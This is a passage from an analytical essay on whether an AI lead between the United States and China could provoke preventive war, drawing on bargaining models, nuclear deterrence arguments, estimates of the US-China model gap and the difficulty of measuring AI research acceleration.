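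The rising state could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, to reduce the incentive to attack them. A front-runner in AI might similarly share its chips or systems. The declining state could make concessions, but a concession that adds to the other side's strength may only invite further demands. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because its leaders believed Stalin would use the advantage to press for more.

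Both countries could also agree not to build superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that both would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. The agreement would therefore depend on each being able to verify the other's compliance.

A state can also prepare to live with a rival's lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) recommends that the United States make itself more resilient instead of joining an all-out race. The cost of such a policy matters because, as Powell shows, spending on deterrence can make war attractive even when power is not shifting. If both states are very patient, at least one will prefer war whenever fighting would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend each period on deterring each other. When Eisenhower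 raised the possibility of starting a war in 1953, he thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that paying to do so indefinitely would "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

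## Whether an AI lead would be decisive and lasting

In the bargaining model, a rival has the strongest reason to attack when losing power would endanger its survival. The argument that an AI lead could pose such a danger rests on five claims: AI speeds up AI research, a small lead therefore grows into a large one, the front-runner turns that lead into economic and military power, this power overcomes even nuclear-armed states, and the lead lasts.

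Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for these claims in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the argument, but they expect that a state reaching for such a lead would provoke sabotage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls Aschenbrenner's position the "dominance doctrine" and points out that it also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it. People who expect humanity to lose control largely agree with the doctrine about how fast AI will advance, but they don't think any state would win the race.

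The argument holds only if all five claims are true. If a government gave each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would give the whole argument a chance of about 17 percent.

### Whether a small lead would grow

AI research still depends partly on the supply of human experts. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does research as well as the best people but 100 times as fast, running as 10,000 copies. Even if this extra labour made progress only ten times faster, they write, a decade of AI development would fit into one year. The independent evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had been until late 2025.

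The main reason to doubt a much larger speed-up is that AI researchers, like human ones, need chips and electricity to run experiments, and adding ten thousand researchers would not add any chips. Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that AI could also speed up chip design and production, but that would take time because someone would still have to build the factories and power stations.

According to the doctrine, once AI runs its own research, any gap between the leader and the others can only widen. This is true of what the AI systems can do, but not necessarily of the time it takes to catch up. Suppose that the front-runner's research becomes ten times faster, and that the rival reaches the same point seven months later. In those seven months, the front-runner makes as much progress as it used to make in 70. But the rival's research is then ten times faster too, so it can make the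 same progress in seven months. It therefore stays seven months behind, even though the gap in ability is much larger than before.

The rival will fall further behind in time as well only if the front-runner has something the rival cannot copy, or uses its lead to hold the rival back. The most likely advantage of the first kind is more computing power. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, treat it as an open question whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing power could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. Aschenbrenner thought that better algorithms accounted for at least half of AI progress, and that within a few years the West's algorithms could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. In that case, a rival that stole the algorithms could make up for a lot of missing hardware.

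Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That forecast will soon be tested; by late 2026 the best Chinese models were still only months behind.

### From better AI to military power

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

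The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The table shows how many years of military progress such leads would be worth if AI made that progress ten times faster, and how large the speed-up would have to be to give the front-runner a 20-year lead.

| AI lead | Worth at ten times the speed | Speed-up needed for a 20-year lead |
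|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3 years | 60 times |
| 7 months | 5.8 years | 34 times |
| 14 months | 11.7 years | 17 times |
| 24 months | 20 years | 10 times |

At ten times the speed, a two-year lead would be enough, but the leads seen so far would not. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be decisive if AI improved explosively, because the first superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking alone. For most other weapons, the table overstates the advantage of a lead, because it assumes that armed forces get new weapons as fast as AI invents them.

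Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues argues that even if AGI worked out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, a government would still need factories, production lines and thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. The people making those decisions would have different goals and information, and better algorithms would not remove the resulting conflicts. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well the armed forces absorb it. He compared having AI without absorbing it to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. The Chinese military seems to agree that absorption matters. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) finds that the PLA treats integration as the key to its plans for AI.

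Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories, and that the leader's economy might then grow by tens of percent a year. Robots are not close to building factories yet. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts their success rate at 89 percent on a set of simulated handling tasks but 12 percent on real household tasks.

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) is the most systematic attempt to work out how AI would change warfare. It divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

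The Lanchester square law, an old mathematical model of combat, measures a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example in which one side has 300 excellent autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, and the other has 950 drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

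The ninefold advantage comes from the Second World War, when Germany's first jet fighter had roughly that edge over the American Mustang. The RAND researchers think this is about as large as an advantage in quality can get against a sophisticated opponent. If they are right, a rival with worse AI but more factories could still compete militarily. Superintelligence might produce a bigger advantage than any in the past, but a rival could offset even a hundredfold edge in quality with only ten times as many aircraft.

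AI would help both the side hiding its forces and the side looking for them. It could combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than any analyst, but it could also direct decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed to avoid satellites. No known method for combining data from many sensors guarantees a quick answer in large cases, so a hider can make the finder's task much harder with cheap decoys.

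AI would probably change command less. Units at the front would still know things that headquarters did not, however intelligent the systems in either place, so commanders would still set goals and let local units decide how to reach them.

In cyber conflict, attackers have the advantage today because they need to find only one flaw, but AI could help defenders by writing software with far fewer flaws. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* likewise predicts that AI will favour attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. A front-runner might therefore have a real advantage in cyberattack for a while, and it would have to build less hardware there than in any other area.

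Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues more generally that being first to use AGI in battle would bring smaller gains than people expect. AGI could make better and faster decisions than people, but a clever opponent avoids being predictable. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that would have failed if the French and British had understood the plan sooner. AGI might have found the same plan, but the risk would have remained. The advantage of speed is also limited. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jamming and nets. Any system that works well quickly becomes a target, so an army can fight only as fast as it can replace its losses.

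Pruet and colleagues describe one way a small lead could still matter a great deal. Some military plans contain traps, which are moves that look good to an opponent who has not thought enough steps ahead. If one side's AI can plan just beyond that point and the other side's cannot, the first side can set traps that the second cannot see. The first side's advantage would therefore jump when its AI passed that point. Fear of such traps might make the weaker side more cautious, but would not help it recognise one.

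The main weakness of the Gulf War comparison is that Iraq had nothing like the coalition's technology. Weisiger expects AGI to crush forces unprepared for modern war but to bring smaller gains against an advanced military, partly because AI well below AGI will provide much of the benefit of speed. China would have such AI even if it were a year behind.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

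Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with cyberattacks, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Its advantage would be decisive only with a "strategic monopoly", which would let it defeat their nuclear forces as well and leave them at its mercy.

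Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably bring a decisive military advantage. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across a border and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Fearon considers both a disarming strike and a perfect defence very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same moment, and thousands of steps would have to go right. If a strike needed 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of success, all of them would succeed only 37 percent of the time. To have a 99 percent chance that every step succeeds, the attacker would need each one to be 99.999 percent reliable. Planners could add backups for some steps, but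 a single mistaken assumption could make many steps fail together.

The attacker could not find out how reliable its plan was, because no one can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force. It could run simulations, but these would depend on guesses about the target's equipment, its people and their reactions. Better AI might improve the simulations, but there might still be no way to check whether it had. Fearon doubts that AGI could even estimate the probability of success reliably.

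A cyberattack on the target's command systems would avoid some of these problems, but its effects would probably be temporary. The attacker would then need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the target recovered.

A perfect defence would be harder still, because it would need to stop every way of delivering a nuclear weapon, not only missiles. The target could also respond while the front-runner was building its new systems, and many of the responses Fearon lists don't require advanced AI.

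| What the front-runner might try | What the target could do |
|---|---|
| Track submarines at sea | Use decoys, move missile submarines into large lakes, or hide weapons on the seabed |
| Find mobile launchers and bombers | Use decoys, keep bombers in the air, or bury spare weapons |
| Disable command systems by cyberattack | Cut the systems off from outside networks and use random codes kept on paper |
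| Shoot down incoming missiles | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, add decoys, or smuggle weapons in beforehand |

Some of these responses have already begun. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences. China, Russia and the United States also each have a lake (Qinghai, Baikal and Superior, respectively) that could hold missile submarines beyond the reach of an enemy navy.

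These measures could preserve deterrence and still make the world more dangerous. A nuclear weapon hidden in a foreign city could fall into the wrong hands, and a missile that accepts no signals after launch cannot be called back. Fearon accepts that such an arms race would carry risks and that AGI might make a first strike more likely to succeed than it is today. He does not expect a leader to order one in cold blood, but in a serious crisis each side might fear that the other was about to strike.

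The OpenAI paper contains the most specific challenge to this confidence. Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deploys, submarine detection would already be fifty years ahead of where planners would have expected it to be at the end of that submarine's service life.

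This is a thought experiment, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can yet predict how much AI will speed up such research, but it gives reasons to take the scenario seriously. Submarines disturb the earth's magnetic field. Sensors made with superconductors can detect such disturbances extremely well, but they usually have to be kept very cold. AI is showing promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make the sensors easier to use at sea. Researchers had not confirmed a breakthrough when the paper came out in February 2026.

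Even after a scientific breakthrough, the front-runner would still have to cover an ocean in sensors, track every submarine continuously, and be able to destroy them all at once. Doing so would deal with only one part of the target's force. The example therefore supports the conclusion that AI could make one part of a nuclear force vulnerable much sooner than its owner planned for, which is weaker than Aschenbrenner's conclusion.

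Fearon and the OpenAI paper disagree mainly about timing. Submarines take decades to plan and build, so a navy could not quickly replace them if they became easy to find, but it could deploy decoys or move weapons elsewhere much sooner. Deterrence would probably survive if these countermeasures were in place before the front-runner's sensors and weapons were ready, or if the rival got similar AI a few months later and could use it to respond. Deterrence would be in real danger if the front-runner could weaken every part of the rival's force at once, in secret, and faster than the rival could react. No one has shown how AI would do this, but no one can rule out that a superintelligence could.

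Because a disarming strike cannot be tested, uncertainty about success discourages the front-runner from attacking, but the rival still has to worry that an attack might work. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI will matter more for stability than what AGI can do. He expects widespread use in armed forces to take more than a few years after AGI arrives, but a rival might not want to wait to find out whether he is right.

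### How long a lead would last

A rival has much more to fear from a permanent lead than from a temporary one. Estimates of the current gap vary with the method, and most compare only models the public can use.

Epoch AI's average of seven months covers the period since 2023, during which every frontier model has been American. Epoch AI also tracks *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best are Chinese. In May 2026 it found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private results are probably the better guide.

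Other estimates compare scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports calculations by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives a smaller gap for October.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
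| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese and American scores, June 2026 | 6%, after 10–15% over the previous year |
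| China Daily | Chinese and American scores, October 2026 | About 3% |

Two models can get similar scores on an easy test and differ greatly on hard work, so a gap of 3 percent does not mean that China has almost caught up. The choice of test matters too. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted the results on the 35 tests that Moonshot itself had published. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

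The trend may also be reversing. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed's reasons included American export controls on chips, the immaturity of China's own chips, and a crackdown on distillation.

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

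Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Bloomberg Intelligence instead emphasises that Chinese companies do more with less computing power. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) adds that China has dozens of strong developers while the United States has three leading ones, so China's progress does not depend on any one company.

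The answer affects how long a lead would last. If the American official is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as American companies get better at blocking distillation. The front-runner could also prevent distillation by keeping its best model for its own use, since rivals would have no outputs to train on. A rival's efficient methods and large number of skilled developers would be much harder to take away.

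Espionage could close a gap even if the front-runner released nothing. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could easily steal the main algorithms from American laboratories, or even the finished model. He also expected that China could make good enough chips, and noted that it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. So although he thought a lead could be decisive, he didn't expect the United States to keep one unless it greatly improved security. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of the forecasts, finds that they have held up better on computing and energy than on politics. The tighter security policy Aschenbrenner expected has not fully arrived, and the United States has loosened some of its export controls.

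China's government may also be content to come second. Mueller suggests that it could let American companies reach AGI first, learn from them, and then try to put the technology to better use. With that plan, it would have little reason to attack those companies.

British leaders were willing to wait in the 1930s partly because they thought Germany's gains would be temporary. How long a shift in power lasts also matters in the bargaining model. With a war cost of 2 for each side, a permanent fall in the declining state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.2 led it to attack.

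Now suppose that the declining state catches up after one period. It gets 1 today and nothing in the next period. From then on it can get at least 4, the value of a war fought on the old terms. That 4 is worth 3.24 today, so waiting is worth 4.24 and the declining state does not attack. The front-runner would not attack during its brief lead either, because war would bring it 6 and waiting 6.4. If the lead lasted two periods, however, waiting would be worth only 3.92 to the declining state, and it would attack.

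If a period is a year, a lead of seven months would not be worth a war, but an expected lead of two years might be. The margins are small. The result also assumes that the front-runner cannot use its temporary lead to do something permanent, such as disarming the rival or destroying its AI industry. If it could, the rival would have as much reason to fear a short lead as a lasting one.

### Marginal, large or survival-threatening

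The evidence from 2026 suggests that an AI lead would shift power only slightly if the rival stays within about a year of the front-runner, uses advanced AI in its own armed forces, and can respond before the front-runner has built new weapons in large numbers. The front-runner might do better in cyberattacks or in a fight over a small territory, but it could not safely threaten the rival's vital interests.

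A large shift in the balance of power is plausible if AI makes research about ten times faster and the rival falls two or more years behind, or if the front-runner turns AI into weapons and factories much faster than armed forces have adopted earlier technologies. The front-runner could then win most conventional conflicts. This would matter a great deal in a dispute like the one over Taiwan, even if both sides could still destroy each other's cities.

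The evidence does not show that an AI lead is likely to shift power enough to threaten a rival's survival. The leader would have to overcome every part of the rival's nuclear force before the rival could adapt, and be confident enough of success to use or threaten an attack it had never tested. Very rapid improvement in AI might make this possible, but the argument for that relies on what superintelligence might invent rather than on anything AI has yet done to a nuclear force.

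A rival might still act on a small chance of such a shift. In the bargaining model, a 17 percent chance of a further loss of 10 would raise the highest war cost the declining state would accept from 5 to about 6.5. If its leaders counted the loss of their country's independence as 100 instead of 10, they would accept a war cost of up to about 20. But a nuclear war could also destroy their country, so they would have to count its cost as something like 100 too, and waiting would still be better.

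## Whether rivals could measure the shift

Leaders who fear a shift in power need some evidence that it is coming. In the past, that evidence was usually physical. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its officers could track construction of the Trans-Siberian railway, which still had a gap at Lake Baikal, and work out how many troops Russia could send east once the line was finished. German generals in 1914 knew that Russia planned to add almost half a million men to its peacetime army by 1917. Israel could watch Iraq build a reactor before bombing it in 1981.

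Leaders could still miscount a rival's weapons. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the United States was. But satellites can at least photograph missiles. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI has no such visible indicators, because most of the progress is in datasets, private code and private computing clusters. A rival would have to combine several kinds of evidence, most of which misled someone in 2026.

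### Chips and computing power

Hardware is the easiest part to see. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of that volume, points out that a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands dominate the supply of advanced AI chips. Large data centres also require conspicuous building work and a lot of electricity. Governments can therefore make informed estimates of a rival's computing power. Brundage thinks this could remain true even if China made more of its own chips, because the most advanced chip factories are too expensive to go unnoticed.

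Even an exact count of chips would leave a lot out. A country can use a data centre in another country, and Chinese companies have reportedly flown suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American chip controls. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a data centre is serving customers or training the next model. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips without changing anything a satellite could see.

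Outsiders try to fill part of this gap by estimating *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates for the company's models have typically been too high. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' capabilities to better algorithms.

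Overestimating the computing power used for a model can mislead a rival about what kind of lead it faces. Suppose Chinese analysts thought an American model had taken ten times as much computing power as it really had. They would conclude that the American lead depended on chips, and might expect to close it by getting more of them. The lead would actually depend on algorithms, and the American company could still extend it by using those algorithms with ten times the computing power.

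### Public tests and unreleased models

A rival can also test the front-runner's products, but this is getting harder to do well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. One reason is that models now get nearly everything right on many tests, so those tests cannot show much further progress.

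Even a clear change in test results can have several explanations. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still updated, points out that the scores of OpenAI's best models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Anthropic may have been getting the same benefit a year later, or its AI may have begun to speed up its research, in which case the faster pace could continue and even increase. The public scores fit both explanations, though a rival has much more to fear from the second.

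The front-runner's best model may also not be public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looks only at released models can argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. He considers that argument much harder to sustain once unreleased models are included.

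A rival that watches product launches will learn of a lead late. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a model may already be helping a company's staff build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

### The pace of research inside a company

The best outside look at a leading AI company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They studied the test scores of unreleased models but did not ask to use the models.

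Brinsa and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and those figures vary a good deal.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version of that report | 1.97 |
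| Anthropic's test scores, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (likely range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Test scores with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic staff, asked in informal polls about their own work | About 12 |

The staff and METR were answering different questions. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the experiment may show nothing useful. A spy who heard only that Anthropic's researchers felt 12 times faster would badly overestimate the company's progress.

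METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. A rival that relied on counting chips would therefore have missed the change. Well-informed people outside the company had not predicted it. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

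Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. It told METR that it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The data that would let a rival measure an AI lead might also help it catch up. Earlier leaders did not face this obstacle to the same degree. Japan, for example, could count Russian trains without learning how to build a railway.

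Stealing the full report would give a rival better numbers, but not a definite answer. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. If a company can cross its own threshold without being sure that it has, a foreign government is unlikely to be more certain.

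### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI has been more open about one measure of its progress. Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, when it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's loss is calculated. The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigns to the fourth. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the words in a long text. OpenAI measured the loss on a sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of training.

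Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next piece of code grew by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second. A foreign intelligence service could easily read this acceleration as the start of runaway progress.

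A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI was mostly catching up on delayed work, in which case progress should slow down again when the backlog runs out. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small.

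Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. A rival that relied on this measure would have thought OpenAI had made little progress, even though its models had improved enormously.

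The opposite mistake is possible now. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of test results do not show the sudden change in the loss record. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly from the figures where OpenAI stood, but he published them because he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Kaplan responded by releasing Anthropic's loss curve. Analysts cannot directly compare the two curves, because the companies use different data and divide text into different units. But they can follow each company's own trend, which they could not do before November.

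### Military adoption

None of these measures shows how much stronger a country's armed forces have become. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this is especially hard to observe because military and civilian AI are closely integrated and often work in the same way. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's. Inspectors would need access to a rival's military and commercial secrets to check what it was using its AI for.

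Hardware would be easier to spot, because a rival could watch the factories that made new drones or submarine sensors. This evidence would be more reliable than any test score, but it would come late. In cyber conflict, a rival might see nothing until an attack.

### When arming is hidden

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied how hidden arming can lead to war. In the basic bargaining model, power shifts without either state choosing it. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state chooses whether to arm, and its new weapons take time to arrive. Its rival may not be able to see what it has chosen.

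If the rival can see everything the other state builds, there is no preventive war. The rival tolerates a build-up too small to be worth a war, and it deters a larger one by credibly threatening to attack before the weapons are ready.

This no longer holds if a state arms in secret. A state that thinks it can escape notice has a reason to arm. Its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion. Some of these attacks will hit states that had not armed.

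Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. International inspectors returned the following month, and in early March 2003 they reported finding no sign that it was. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

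American leaders had a reason not to treat the lack of evidence as proof that Iraq had no nuclear programme. Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons in secret after Israel destroyed its reactor in 1981, and inspectors found after the 1991 war that it had got much further than outsiders had realised. Having underestimated the programme once, American officials overestimated it before the 2003 war. They also expected that war to be easy, so they were willing to act on weaker evidence than they would have needed against a stronger country.

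A front-runner in AI could find itself in Iraq's position, truthfully denying that it had a superintelligent system in some unmarked data centre but with no easy way to prove it. Between nuclear-armed countries, the comparison is most relevant to sabotage, because leaders might think they could tolerate the consequences if their suspicions proved wrong.

### How likely the shift has to be

The bargaining model can show how much doubt is enough to prevent an attack. Suppose, as before, that a declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now and that a shift would cut this to 0.2. War lowers its payoff by 3, and the shift will come either next period or never.

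War today is worth 6 − 3, or 3. If the state waits, it can get at most 1 today. If the shift then comes, it has nothing left to bargain with. If the shift never comes, it can still get 3. So if r is the chance of the shift, waiting is worth:

1 + 0.9 × 3 × (1 − r)

This is less than 3 when r is above about 26 percent. The state should then attack, even though the shift will probably never happen.

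If the shift would also bring a further loss of 10, such as the end of the state's independence, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (3 × (1 − r) − 10r). The threshold then drops to about 6 percent, assuming the state could not avoid this loss by fighting later. Doubts large enough to deter a state with only some territory at stake may do little to deter one that fears for its survival.

These thresholds don't account for what a state might learn by waiting. It may find out that the shift is coming while it can still attack on the old terms. If it expects such a warning half the time, only half of the danger remains, so both thresholds double.

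| What the shift would cost the declining state | No chance of a warning | Even chance of a warning in time |
|---|---|---|
| The disputed good | 26% | 52% |
| The disputed good and a further loss of 10 | 6% | 12% |

If the chance of a timely warning is above about 74 percent, a state with only the disputed good at stake should wait even if it is sure the shift is coming, because it can probably attack later if it has to. Good measurement therefore makes an early attack less attractive. But the warning must come before the shift, and a test result from a model the front-runner has been using in secret for six months may come too late. The state must also still be able to attack successfully when it gets the warning.

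The calculation also shows that analysts could recommend opposite decisions depending on how they interpret one chart. Suppose Chinese analysts put the chance of a decisive American lead next year at 10 percent, and then see OpenAI's loss record. If they think such a curve is four times as likely to appear when a decisive lead is coming, their estimate should rise to about 31 percent, which is above the 26 percent threshold. If they find gw's explanation persuasive and think the curve is only twice as likely, their estimate should rise to about 18 percent, which is below the threshold.

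Mistaken attacks would be common in such a world. In models like Debs and Monteiro's, a state that can arm in secret does so just often enough to leave its rival undecided about attacking. If the rival has no other information and its threshold is 26 percent, about three in four attacks would hit a state that had not armed. At a threshold of 6 percent, more than nine in ten would.

If war cost 10 instead of 3, the threshold for the state that fears a further loss would rise from 6 percent to about 56 percent. So the very low thresholds apply only if leaders believe they can attack at fairly low cost.

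AI only partly resembles the earlier cases in how well rivals could measure the shift. A rival could see that an AI lead was growing, but probably not how large it was or when it would start to matter militarily. This would make it harder for advocates of an attack to prove their case, but it might not stop them, because leaders who fear for their country's survival may not ask for proof.

### Whether a faster race would be clearer

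Kreps thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. States that cannot tell what a rival can do tend to assume the worst. Her example is the early nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that reaching AGI quickly, and openly enough for other governments to follow test results and the scale of training, would leave less time for such mistakes. She also hopes AGI could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

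Brundage sees the speed of change as the danger. Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence, set up hotlines and get used to talking to each other, yet they created their first hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike at once, even with incomplete information. Competition also tempts companies to rush. Brundage notes that AI companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, while outside testers now often get only days or weeks.

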